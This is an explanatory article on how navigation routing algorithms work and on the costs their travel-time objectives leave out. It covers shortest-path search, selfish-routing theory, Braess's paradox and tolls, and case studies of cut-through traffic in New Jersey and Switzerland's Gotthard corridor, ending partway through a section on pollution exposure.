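# Routing algorithms and the costs their objectives leave out

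## What does a routing algorithm optimise, and what does it leave out?

A routing algorithm is a procedure that compares paths through a network on a stated measure and returns the one that scores best. Airlines use routing algorithms to plan flights and school districts use them to schedule buses, but most people use them through a navigation service, such as Google Maps, Waze or TomTom, which recommends routes to drivers. Lau (2020) reported in *Google Maps 101* that people drove more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps.

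A routing algorithm usually minimises travel time. On that measure, a street that saves a driver three minutes gets the same score whether or not it runs past a school or under bedroom windows. The algorithm can therefore bring noise, danger and delay to people who have never used the app, even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

### Finding the shortest path

Routing software stores a road map as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points are junctions and the links are stretches of road. Each link has an edge cost, normally the predicted number of minutes it takes to drive. The cost of a route is the sum of its edge costs.

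The standard way to find the cheapest route is Dijkstra's algorithm, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, set it out as follows. The algorithm keeps, for every junction, the best time found so far: zero for the start, infinity for everywhere else. Then it repeats one step. It takes the unfinished junction with the lowest time, marks that time as final, and checks whether the roads leading out of the junction give any neighbouring junction a better time. If $d_u$ is the time to junction $u$ and $c(uv)$ is the cost of the road from $u$ to $v$, the check is the update rule that Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses*, set out for computer science teachers:

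$$d_v \leftarrow \min\{d_v,\; d_u + c(uv)\}$$

A driver wants to get from A to E on an invented map with five junctions. The roads and their travel times in minutes are A to B (4), A to C (2), C to B (1), B to D (5), C to D (8), C to E (12) and D to E (3). Each row below shows the best times found so far, after the algorithm has finished with one more junction.

| Junction now final | Best time to B | to C | to D | to E |
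|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 minutes | 4 | 2 | none yet | none yet |
| C, at 2 minutes | 3 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| B, at 3 minutes | 3 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| D, at 8 minutes | 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| E, at 11 minutes | 3 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The direct road from A to B takes 4 minutes, but going through C takes 3, so the algorithm lowers its travel time for B, and therefore for D and E. The fastest route is A, C, B, D, E, which takes 11 minutes. The more obvious route, A, B, D, E, takes 12.

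The algorithm can treat a time as final before it has covered the whole map because no edge cost is negative. When it settles C at 2 minutes, the only other junction it has reached is B, at 4 minutes. Any other route to C would have to go through B, so it would take at least 4 minutes.

Real maps are far larger, and production systems do a lot of work in advance to speed up the search. Bast and colleagues report that software can compute driving directions across a continent in milliseconds or less, and that all the leading methods for road networks find provably exact solutions. So if a route does harm, the cause is very unlikely to be the search itself and more likely to be the numbers assigned to the roads.

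### Where the minutes come from

Some of the numbers are based on the type of road. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:highway*, a guide for the volunteers who draw the free map OpenStreetMap, ranks roads by importance in the network, from motorways down through trunk, primary, secondary and tertiary roads to minor through roads and then residential streets. It defines a residential street as one that gives access to housing and does not serve to connect settlements. It also has a class for "living streets", where pedestrians have legal priority over cars.

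Routing software then has to convert a road's class into a travel time. The open-source routing engine OSRM uses a file called a profile, which specifies the roads a vehicle may use and its speed on each. *Car profile*, a copy of the engine's file for cars, gives a motorway 90 kilometres an hour, a primary road 65, a residential street 25 and a living street 10. A kilometre therefore takes 40 seconds on a motorway and 2 minutes 24 seconds on a residential street. The table represents the judgement that a street is for its residents as a low speed, which keeps through traffic away while the main road flows. If a queue slows the motorway to 20 kilometres an hour, a kilometre there takes 3 minutes, and the residential street becomes the faster of the two.

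Commercial services detect the queue from their users' phones. According to Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts*, the most critical input is aggregated, anonymised data from Google Maps, which the company uses to calculate current vehicle speeds. It adds historical patterns for the time of day and day of the week, data from partners such as local transport departments, and users' reports of crashes and roadworks. Lau's example of a historical pattern is the 280 freeway in Northern California, where traffic typically moves at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. At those speeds, a ten-mile drive would take about 9 minutes in the morning and 30 to 40 in the afternoon.

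Current speeds aren't enough to predict a trip's travel time, because the driver won't reach most of the route until later. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google dealt with this. Google divides roads into segments averaging 50 to 100 metres and joins about 20 of these into a chain. For each segment, a neural network that operates on the road graph receives the speeds and travel times from the last 17 two-minute windows, their averages around that hour over the past 17 weeks, and the segment's length and road class. The network is trained on the times real vehicles took to cover each stretch, and it predicts the travel time for a car that enters the chain now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. For a long trip, the software predicts the travel time for the first chain, uses it to work out when the car will reach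 the next one, and interpolates a prediction for that moment.

Dijkstra's algorithm can return a slower route when edge costs change over time. Bellenguez and colleagues construct a road that takes 10 minutes for anyone who enters it before minute 2 and 1 minute for anyone who enters later. Entering early is then a disadvantage, which the unmodified algorithm does not account for. They call such roads unusual and prove that the algorithm remains correct as long as a car that enters a road later never leaves it earlier.

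### What the minutes stand for

An objective function is the formula whose value an optimiser tries to minimise or maximise. For a fastest-route search, it is the sum of the predicted minutes. A constraint is a condition that a route must meet to be a candidate at all. For example, a car can't take a flight of steps or drive the wrong way down a one-way street, however much time that would save. Software can represent a constraint as an infinite cost, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) does. If the cost were finite, the software would still choose the forbidden route when the alternatives were slow enough.

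A routing algorithm can minimise costs other than time. Users of OSRM, for example, can write a profile that makes the engine search for the shortest car route, or for the safest or greenest bicycle route. Travel time is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable stand-in that covers only part of what people care about. Even drivers care about other things, such as avoiding u-turns and gravel.

Predicted travel time on its own is a fairly rough guide to what drivers want. Google's engineers took trips that people had driven with the app's navigation running and, for several ways of scoring routes, checked how often the best-scoring route was exactly the one the driver took. Predicted time alone matched 39% of trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like u-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 43%. A score learned from over 100 million recorded routes, by inferring the costs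 that would explain drivers' choices, reached 50%. Exact matching is a strict test, because a route that differs by one block counts as a miss, and the fastest route scored about 65% on a more lenient measure of overlap. Some of the agreement may also come from drivers following the app's suggestion.

The learned score is a better proxy only for what drivers want. It is based on drivers' choices, so a resident's lost sleep can affect it only if drivers already avoid the street, either for the resident's sake or for reasons of their own. Drivers' interests do sometimes coincide with residents'. Lau explains that Google Maps considers the size and directness of a road, because a highway is often more efficient than a smaller road with many stops. That preference keeps a good deal of traffic out of side streets, but it would disappear on any day when the side street was more efficient.

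### Costs outside the score

Two terms describe what the objective function omits. A side effect is any effect of a system's actions other than the one it was set to achieve, whoever bears it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Students have told Bellenguez and colleagues that navigation tools sent them down secondary roads that had not been cleared of snow. The danger was a side effect, but it was not an externality insofar as it fell on drivers who had accepted the route. Exhaust that drifts into a home beside the road is both a side effect and an externality, because the residents took no part in choosing the route.

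Externalities can be good as well. A car that leaves a queue makes the queue one car shorter for the strangers behind it.

Bellenguez and colleagues ask their students to list everyone with a stake in a navigation app, because students tend to name only the user. Their own list includes the company that runs the service, its advertisers, public authorities, and local residents, who want to live somewhere quiet, safe and unpolluted. The fastest-route calculation accounts only for the driver. Jane Macfarlane made the same observation in *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* reprints. She wrote that the apps are usually meant to find the quickest trip for each driver individually, whether or not residential streets can absorb the traffic.

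Complaints about navigation apps often run this problem together with two others.

One of them is a wrong prediction, as when the app predicts 13 minutes and the drive takes 20. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report that their model cut the number of trips with an error above a set threshold by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Bad map data produces a similar failure. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a usable road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The road's edge cost was therefore far too high, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. Failures like these hurt the driver, so the company has good reason to fix them. It can detect them by comparing predicted times with actual times and by seeing which roads drivers took anyway. The learned score corrected the Nottingham error.

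The other is a flaw in the score that the optimiser exploits. Suppose a company wants shorter trips, but scores its routing software on how few minutes drivers spend "in traffic", counting every minute below 10 kilometres an hour. Software heavily optimised for this score could send drivers on long loops around the town at a steady 50 kilometres an hour, which would improve the score but get them home later.

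A fast route past somebody's bedroom can disturb the person sleeping there even when the algorithm works as intended. The company wants short trips, makes them the objective and gets them. The trip record looks the same as the record of a harmless trip, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't help because the predicted time is already right to the minute.

### A motorway and a village

Suppose a motorway with a queue takes 16 minutes to drive, a street through a village takes 13, and both times stay fixed. In reality, the times would change as drivers switched from one road to the other.

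The algorithm compares 13 minutes through the village with 16 minutes in the queue and recommends the village. If an hour of a driver's time is worth 12 euros, a minute is worth 20 cents, and each diverted driver gains 60 cents. Suppose that each passing car costs the residents a combined 1 euro in noise, dirt and risk. With 500 diverted cars an hour, the drivers gain 300 euros and the residents lose 500, so together they are 200 euros an hour worse off than if everyone had stayed in the queue. The algorithm has made no error by its own measure, because it compares only travel times.

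The conclusion depends heavily on that 1 euro. At 40 cents a car, the residents would lose 200 euros an hour and the drivers would gain 300, so the diversion would have a net benefit, though the residents would still bear the cost of saving other people time. The algorithm's recommendation doesn't depend on the figure, because the residents' cost appears nowhere in the edge costs. It returns the village street whether that cost is 40 cents, 1 euro or 100 euros a car.

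## What happens when every driver is given their own fastest route?

In the village example, the street took 13 minutes however many cars used it, but on a real busy road, each additional car slows the others a little. This delay is an externality, like noise, but it falls on other drivers. If one more car adds a tenth of a second to each of 1,000 other trips, those drivers lose 100 seconds in total, and the new driver hardly notices. A search for one driver's quickest route counts the delay that driver will face but not the delay they will add to other people's trips.

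### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920, and *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses it to introduce the subject. Two roads join the same two towns. The wide road is long and always takes an hour. The narrow road is shorter but clogs, and takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it. If a quarter of the drivers take it, the trip lasts 15 minutes, and if all do, it lasts an hour.

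The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less if anybody is on the wide one, so every driver takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by being the only one to switch routes. At a user equilibrium, all routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route is quicker.

The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers together. With a share $x$ on the narrow road, the average time in hours is

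$$T(x) = x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2$$

The slope of this curve is $2x - 1$, which is zero at $x = 1/2$. With half the drivers on each road, the narrow road takes half an hour, the wide road still takes an hour, and the average falls from 1 hour to 0.75. Nobody has a longer trip than before. But this split won't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the wide road can save half an hour by moving to the narrow one, and the saving disappears as more drivers switch.

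Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) point out in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the same user equilibrium arises when a shortest-path computation, rather than the drivers, picks the routes, provided that it measures length by current delay. A navigation service that gives each user the quickest route therefore pushes traffic towards that equilibrium, and does so faster than drivers could by trial and error.

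### How large the loss can be

On Pigou's roads, the average trip at user equilibrium takes 4/3 as long as at the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no road network can have a worse ratio if the delay on every road is linear in traffic, regardless of the network's size or how many origins and destinations it has. Linear here means that a road carrying $x$ cars takes $ax + b$ minutes, where $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative constants.

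The proof starts with the total time that cars spend on such a road, $ax^2 + bx$ minutes, to which one more car adds $2ax + b$ minutes. If half the cars are removed from every route in the user equilibrium, one more car on a road adds $2a(x/2) + b = ax + b$ minutes, which is the time a trip on that road took at full traffic. Those trip times were equal on all the routes in use, so the added minutes are now equal too, and moving a car from one route to another can't lower the total. The reduced traffic is therefore at the system optimum for half the cars, and its total time is at least a quarter of the original. Putting the other cars back, by whatever routes, adds at least one original trip time per car, or half the original total. So even the best routing of the full traffic takes at least three quarters of the time that the user equilibrium takes.

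Travel time on a real road usually stays about the same until the road is nearly full and then rises sharply. Transport engineers often describe this nonlinear delay with the fourth power of traffic. For such roads, Roughgarden gives the worst ratio of total time at user equilibrium to the best possible total as roughly 2.15. Pigou's roads reach this ratio if the narrow one takes $x^4$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers using it. At user equilibrium, everybody still takes the narrow road and spends an hour. At the system optimum, about two thirds of the drivers would use it and take 12 minutes, the rest would spend an hour on the wide road, and the average would be 28 minutes. With steeper curves, the ratio has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that if more traffic never makes a road faster, the total time at user equilibrium is no more than the best possible total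 for twice as many cars.

These are upper bounds, not forecasts. In a network where every road's delay is proportional to its traffic ($b = 0$ everywhere), the user equilibrium is the system optimum. Drivers in Pigou's example lose time because an extra car affects delay very differently on the two roads, and they cannot tell this from travel time alone.

### A new road that slows everybody down

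In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that an extra road can make every trip longer. *Braess's Paradox* (Rathour, 2021) reproduces a popular example from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012). In this example, 4,000 cars travel from A to B through either C or D. The roads from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ cars use it. The roads from C to B and from A to D are wide and always take 45 minutes. The cars split evenly between the two routes, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes. Every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

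Then the city builds a link from C to D with a travel time of zero. The first driver to try A, C, D, B gets there in 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. The others follow, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, and a wide road takes 45. Everyone ends up driving both narrow roads, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from HEGL, a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, gives the time of a single driver who returns to one of the old routes as 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so no driver saves time by switching back.

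With perfect coordination, the link would save drivers an average of 19 seconds each. The system optimum puts 500 cars on it, which leaves 2,250 on each narrow road at 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers who use the link take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5, for an average of 64.7, compared with 65 before the link. This pattern is best for drivers as a group, but it is hard to recommend to most of them because 3,500 would have to accept a longer trip than they had before the link, while the other 500 got home 20 minutes sooner.

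A navigation service can in effect add a link to the road network without any construction. A back street that only locals know is not part of the network for other drivers until an app starts recommending it. Whether trips then get longer or shorter depends on the delays of the particular roads. Harmful links are hard to find in a real city. Roughgarden shows that if P and NP differ, as computer scientists conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better result than leaving every road open, even when delay is linear.

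### The marginal-cost toll

Pigou's remedy was to charge drivers for the delay they cause. Let $\ell(x)$ be the time a road takes with $x$ cars on it. The cars spend $x\,\ell(x)$ on the road in total, and the extra time from one more car is the derivative of that product:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,\ell(x)\big] = \ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$$

The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver already takes into account. The second is the delay the new driver causes all the others, which is the slowdown $\ell'(x)$ from one more car multiplied by the $x$ cars it affects. The marginal-cost toll is a charge equal to this second term.

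On Pigou's narrow road, $\ell(x) = x$, so $\ell'(x) = 1$ and the toll is $x$. At the system optimum $x$ is one half, which makes the toll worth half an hour. The wide road never slows down, so its toll is zero. A driver now compares 30 minutes plus a charge worth 30 minutes on the narrow road with 60 minutes on the wide one. The totals are equal, so nobody gains by switching and the half-and-half split holds. If an hour of a driver's time is worth 12 euros, the toll is 6 euros. Roughgarden credits Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten with the general proof, in 1956, that tolls calculated at the system optimum make that optimum a user equilibrium.

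Drivers gain nothing from the toll until someone returns the money to them. Those on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour of their time, and those on the wide road take as long as before, so the whole saving goes to whoever collects the toll.

The derivation also shows that a navigation app's edge costs omit the term $x\,\ell'(x)$. Roughgarden and Tardos describe this term, which drivers at equilibrium disregard, as the difference between the user equilibrium and the system optimum. A routing service that added it to every edge cost could in principle steer its users to the system optimum with an ordinary shortest-path search and no tolls.

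A routing service could reduce the average travel time without controlling every driver. Roughgarden analyses traffic in which a central planner routes a fraction of the drivers and the rest choose selfishly. On Pigou's roads, a service with a fifth of the drivers could send them all down the wide road. The narrow road would then take 0.8 hours, and the average would fall from 1 hour to 0.2 + 0.8² = 0.84. With half the drivers, the service could reach the optimum of 0.75. In both cases, its customers would spend an hour on the wide road while other drivers took 48 minutes or less. A rival service could win those customers over by sending them down the narrow road.

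### Los Angeles with and without apps

The theory so far assumes that every driver knows every road. Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, dropped that assumption and modelled two kinds of driver. In their model, drivers with an app take the fastest route. Drivers without one have limited knowledge of small roads and current delays, and they favour high-capacity roads, which seem safer and faster to them. A traffic pattern is an equilibrium when neither kind of driver can do better by their own measure, according to the slides for the work (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*). The team computed equilibria on a road map of Los Angeles for different fractions of drivers with apps.

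Research quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) found that app-based routing could add up to 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour on local roads, which the researchers describe as a threefold increase on low-capacity roads. Vehicle-miles on high-capacity roads fell by only 10%. Total mileage fell because app users took more efficient routes. As more drivers used apps, the share of all drivers who spent between 10 and 20 minutes on small roads rose sharply.

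The direction of this result follows almost directly from the assumption that drivers without an app avoid small streets, since giving them an app can only send more of them there. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Main roads carry so much traffic that diverting a modest share of it can overwhelm streets that had very little, and that would hold under less extreme assumptions about what drivers know.

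*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) reports a similar shift in the San Francisco Bay Area, in a simulation where vehicles could change route during the trip. In the morning peak, 440 kilometres of road were congested, including 110 kilometres of local roads where rerouting had created new congestion. Traffic on local roads grew most in San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont. The maps for this result mark roads with traffic above three quarters of capacity, so traffic on some of the 110 kilometres may have been heavy but still moving.

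### Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, used the routes that real companies recommend. They estimated the trips in each city's busiest morning hour from GPS records of private cars. For every trip, they requested a route from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings (fastest, shortest, and eco-routing, which trades travel time against fuel). They then simulated all the trips together in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that models queues and junctions.

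The adoption rate is the share of vehicles that follow a navigation service's recommendations. The researchers raised it from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and at each step they picked the followers at random ten times. The simulator, SUMO, chose the fastest routes for the remaining cars after multiplying the travel time of each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5. It did this separately for each car, so two drivers making the same trip could take quite different roads. The researchers assumed that the services optimise each request separately, since a company can't enforce or predict drivers' compliance.

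The researchers measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car uses. It rose by about 1% or less at low adoption rates and fell once adoption passed a threshold between 25% and 50%. Compared with no adoption, full adoption lowered it by 12 to 14% in Florence, 10 to 14% in Rome and 4 to 7% in Milan. A 14% fall means that about one in seven of the segments that had carried cars no longer did, which is a relief for the people who live along them.

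Traffic shifted to high-capacity roads, which make up about 6% of the network in these cities. Between no adoption and full adoption, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence, from 10 to 26% in Milan and from 26 to 34% in Rome. Simulated noise and particulates followed almost exactly the same pattern, so they also became more concentrated. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that homes near such roads, often on the edge of the city, would be exposed to the increase.

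The effect on total emissions depended on how busy the roads were. In light traffic, all the services cut carbon dioxide in Florence (by 2 to 5% at full adoption) and Milan (by 7 to 11%), while in Rome three cut it and three raised it slightly. In heavy traffic, the first adopters lowered emissions in all three cities, but later ones often undid part of the gain, most clearly in Rome. Emissions in Florence were lowest at 70 to 80% adoption. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom settings kept lowering emissions up to full adoption, for a total cut of 19 to 22%, while Mapbox did best at 60% adoption and Bing Maps at 70%.

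| Service, in heavy traffic in Rome | Adoption rate with the lowest CO2 | Rise above the no-adoption level at higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |
| TomTom Shortest | 60% | none reported |
| TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | none reported |

Cornacchia and colleagues say that for most services the environmental benefits vanish between 60 and 80% adoption. This summarises their figures loosely, since four of the six services in Milan still cut emissions by about a fifth when every car followed them. The services favoured different kinds of road in each city. In Rome they sent cars to a few major roads that were already heavily used. In Milan they favoured roads that had been lightly used, and in Florence they filled an arterial road that had spare capacity until adoption was high.

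TomTom's eco-routing followed the same pattern as the other services, even though its objective includes fuel. A route that burns little fuel when one car takes it can burn more when thousands do, because they queue, and a search that handles one request at a time doesn't account for the queue. In Rome, the eco setting's performance took longer to decline than that of the other services, so a better edge cost seems to have delayed the problem there without removing it.

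The team then repeated the experiment on an artificial 10-by-10 grid of identical roads, to check that the results weren't due to the layouts of the three Italian cities. When all the cars had the same start and destination, routes became less diverse as adoption rose, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of cars at right angles to the first, emissions stopped falling. So concentrating traffic on fewer routes was a problem for emissions only when the streams met at the same junctions.

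Google's own simulation is more favourable. Cornacchia and colleagues report that the company simulated Salt Lake City and found that its routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide by 1.7%. Google has an interest in such a result, but the Italian figures don't make it implausible, since they include larger cuts in emissions at many adoption rates. The two sets of results would conflict only if one city at one level of traffic were typical of all the others. The Salt Lake City figures are also citywide averages, which could improve even if some streets got much worse.

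### Side streets or main roads?

In Los Angeles the simulated apps moved traffic from main roads to side streets, and in Italy they did the opposite. The same algorithm can produce both results, because the two teams chose very different drivers to compare with app users.

In Thai and colleagues' model, drivers without apps keep to the main roads, so an app moves some of them onto side streets. In the Italian simulations, drivers without apps make random errors that spread them across the road network, so an app moves them back onto the fast roads. Cornacchia and colleagues got consistent results when they varied the size of these errors, but the errors were never biased towards main roads, as real drivers' choices seem to be. *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) cites research that drivers mostly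 prefer highways, ring roads and major arterials to secondary roads, and an estimate that 16% of routes using a highway have a quicker alternative. A fastest-route app would take drivers on those routes off the highway. The Italian baseline therefore probably overstates how much traffic apps remove from side streets, just as the Los Angeles baseline probably overstates how much they add.

Queues also matter, because a fastest-route search switches from the main road to a side street once the main road is congested. The Italian team requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic. This excluded accidents and roadworks that the simulator couldn't reproduce, but it also prevented the simulated services from detecting jams forming on the roads they had recommended. The Bay Area cars could change route during the trip, and their detours created congestion on local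 roads. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) adds that most studies of app users cover a single corridor or a small network, where one diversion can dominate the result.

A city can therefore have both problems. If every car follows an app, most side streets may get quieter while the few that bypass a jammed main road fill up. Direct measurement would show how common each case is, but it is difficult. Cornacchia and colleagues note that a company running a trial on real roads would observe only its own users and could never repeat the same morning with the apps switched off.

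### Only drivers' time counts

Coordinated routing would remove the waste in Pigou's and Braess's examples, and it is tempting to think that it would protect the village as well. But the system optimum has an objective function of its own. Roughgarden and Tardos define the cost of a traffic pattern $f$ as

$$C(f) = \sum_{e} \ell_e(f_e)\, f_e$$

Total travel time is the sum, over every road $e$, of the time it takes to drive the road multiplied by the number of cars on it. The sum includes every driver but leaves out the people who live beside the roads.

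In the village example, both travel times are fixed, so one more car delays nobody and the marginal-cost toll is zero on both roads. All 500 cars an hour therefore go through the village in both the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

Coordination can even bring traffic to a village that selfish drivers leave alone. Suppose that Pigou's hour-long road, which never clogs, runs past a row of houses, and that 1,000 drivers make the trip. Left to themselves, they all take the narrow road. A marginal-cost toll on that road produces the system optimum by moving 500 cars to the road past the houses. The drivers save a total of 250 hours, worth 3,000 euros at 12 euros an hour. If each passing car costs the residents 1 euro, they lose 500 euros, but the change is still a net gain overall. If each car costs them more than 6 euros, their losses exceed the drivers' savings and the selfish pattern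 is better.

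## What has optimised routing cost the places it passes through?

In CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*, residents of Haywood Avenue in Piscataway, New Jersey, describe lines of cars that stretch for blocks while drivers wait to turn left onto a busy road. The cars block driveways, and one resident, Christine Theofanides, said a neighbour had waited more than 20 minutes to get out of hers. Residents also say that commuters often speed and that the problem has lasted about two years. Local officials blame navigation apps, which they say send drivers bound for the I-287 motorway through the neighbourhood at rush hour to save a few minutes.

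The police have added signs and plan to install rumble strips. Mayor Brian Wahler said the town might have to ban some left turns, but he doesn't want to move the traffic into another neighbourhood. According to Wahler, state officials contacted companies such as Waze without success.

The residents filmed the queues, so there is little doubt that they exist, but the share of traffic that comes from apps is much less certain. CBS News gives no traffic counts, speeds or noise readings, and no figures for the street before the trouble began. The residents' loss of 1 euro a car in the village example was an invented figure, and this evidence is not enough to calculate a real one for Haywood Avenue.

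The drivers who use the shortcut may not gain much either. Once traffic reaches a user equilibrium, Haywood Avenue takes about as long as the main approach to the motorway, but the cars still block its driveways.

### Did an app send the cars?

Complaints like Piscataway's are at least a decade old. In Public Radio East's *The Road Less Traveled* (2016), somebody counts thirty cars waiting on a street in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles. Preet Dhillon, who grew up on the street, attributes the queue to Waze. The app had almost 2 million users in Los Angeles at the time. It prioritised avoiding traffic, whereas apps like Google Maps also considered distance and how complicated the trip was. Dhillon is a better witness than a newcomer because she could compare the street with how it used to be, but she couldn't see which drivers were using Waze.

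Reporters at the television station WAVY in Virginia looked up a route on Google Maps between two places in Virginia Beach. On that occasion, the app recommended Sullivan Boulevard, a narrow street with no pavements, instead of the multi-lane main roads. When the reporters asked how residents knew that the drivers cutting through were following apps, the city's traffic engineer, Valerie Henchel, said it was hard to prove. One driver told them he used Sullivan Boulevard as a cut-through all the time, but he may well have known the street without any app.

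Waze's defence was that drivers had looked for alternatives to main roads long before navigation apps existed. They had, so a traffic count alone can't measure an app's effect. Suppose a side street carried 100 cars an hour ten years ago and carries 300 now. The extra 200 drivers might be app users, local people whose usual road has become slower, or customers of a new supermarket. Even if all 300 drivers had an app running, some of them would have taken the street anyway.

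### The queue at the Gotthard

Better records exist for the Gotthard corridor in the Swiss canton of Uri, where the A2 motorway, one of Europe's main north–south routes, enters a tunnel under the Alps. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) reports that, for safety, the authorities let at most 1,000 car units an hour into the tunnel in each direction, with a lorry counting as three. Traffic above that limit has to wait or take another route. The Swiss federal government's report *Ausweichverkehr entlang der Nord-Süd-Achsen im Alpenraum* (Bundesrat, 2024) counts 125 days in 2022 when the southbound queue exceeded 3 kilometres. On 36 of those days it exceeded 8 kilometres, with waits of more than 80 minutes, and on two it exceeded 20 kilometres.

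Between the villages of Silenen and Göschenen, the valley's only other road is a cantonal road built for local traffic. It runs through village centres and is so narrow in places that oncoming vehicles struggle to pass. Some drivers leave the queue and take it. According to the Bundesrat, local people then face longer trips, disrupted buses, a higher risk of crashes, slower emergency services, and more noise and exhaust.

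The Bundesrat states, as do Zeiter and colleagues, that navigation systems suggest the cantonal road when the motorway is jammed, but neither reports how many drivers follow the suggestion. A sample survey for the government found that up to 80% of vehicles on the busiest days had foreign number plates. Drivers from abroad are less likely to know the road already, so apps plausibly matter a great deal here. But the valley has only one alternative route, and a driver could find it by following the car in front.

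The detour sends more cars through the villages without saving tunnel-bound drivers any time overall. The same number of cars can enter the tunnel each hour whichever road they arrive by, so a driver who uses the cantonal road to pass the queue and rejoins the motorway just before the tunnel only changes the order in which cars go in. At 1,000 cars an hour, each car takes up 3.6 seconds of the tunnel's capacity. A driver who gets ahead of 500 others saves 30 minutes, and those 500 lose 3.6 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. Drivers who take the pass road over the mountain instead do free up places in the tunnel, but that road is closed for about half the year, and they too reach it through the villages.

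In February 2023, campaigners gave the cantonal government a petition with more than 3,000 signatures asking for protection against the diverted traffic. According to Kanton Uri's leaflet for residents, *Staumanagement Uri* (2023), the authorities lowered the speed limit on the motorway approach to 80 kilometres an hour so that holiday traffic would reach the canton more slowly. The Swiss Times' *Uri implements further traffic measures for traffic jams at the Gotthard* (2024) reported that from March 2024 the canton also planned to close the southbound motorway entrances at Göschenen and Wassen once the queue reached 3 kilometres. With the entrances closed, drivers who have bypassed the queue can't rejoin the motorway ahead of it, so they have no reason to take the detour.

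AfBN's *Öffnung des Gotthardpasses* (2026), a notice from the federal roads office, describes an exit lane about 3 kilometres long that lets drivers heading for the pass get past the queue without leaving the motorway for the villages. The Bundesrat also wants to test traffic lights that would release cars from the motorway exits gradually. Together with lights at the village entrances, they would slow the detour until it saved no time. An app that uses live speeds should then stop recommending it. These measures disadvantage local drivers, who may face long detours to get onto the motorway when the authorities close a junction.

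Kanton Uri told residents in *Staumanagement Uri* (2024) that the 2023 measures had achieved the desired results on all but a few days. The canton was judging its own programme, and the exceptions matter because the worst harm comes on a small number of holiday weekends. On Saturday 18 July 2026, about 60 people stopped traffic in the village of Amsteg by walking over a pedestrian crossing, according to blue News' *Residents of Uri Protest Against Detour Traffic in Amsteg* (2026). The queue at the tunnel was 20 kilometres long that morning, and there were also long waits on the cantonal road from Schattdorf to Göschenen. The protest's organisers said the traffic was overwhelming residents despite the measures.

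### From the exhaust pipe to the people

Zeiter and colleagues tried to estimate how the traffic affects the air that people in Uri breathe. They distinguish emission, the pollution that leaves the exhaust pipe, from exposure, the pollution that reaches people. Suppose a car emits 10 grams of a pollutant on a route past 20 people, and 8 grams on a route past 400 people who live equally close to the road. If each person's exposure is proportional to the grams emitted, the relative total exposures are 10 × 20 = 200 and 8 × 400 = 3,200. The second route has lower emissions but 16 times the exposure.

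The first of their model's four stages simulates traffic. It uses SUMO, the simulator the Italian team also used, to track every vehicle second by second through six villages in turn. The researchers used reconstructed traffic for two days in 2024: Saturday 20 July, one of the busiest, and Wednesday 20 November, one of the quietest. They added randomly generated trips by residents and, in the main comparison, let 5% of vehicles look for a faster route every six minutes.

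The second stage calculates emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration. These details matter because queuing cars pollute more. Zeiter and colleagues cite a simulation of a roundabout in Madrid, in which nitrogen oxide emissions on the same route were 42.6% higher in stop-and-go traffic than in free-flowing traffic.

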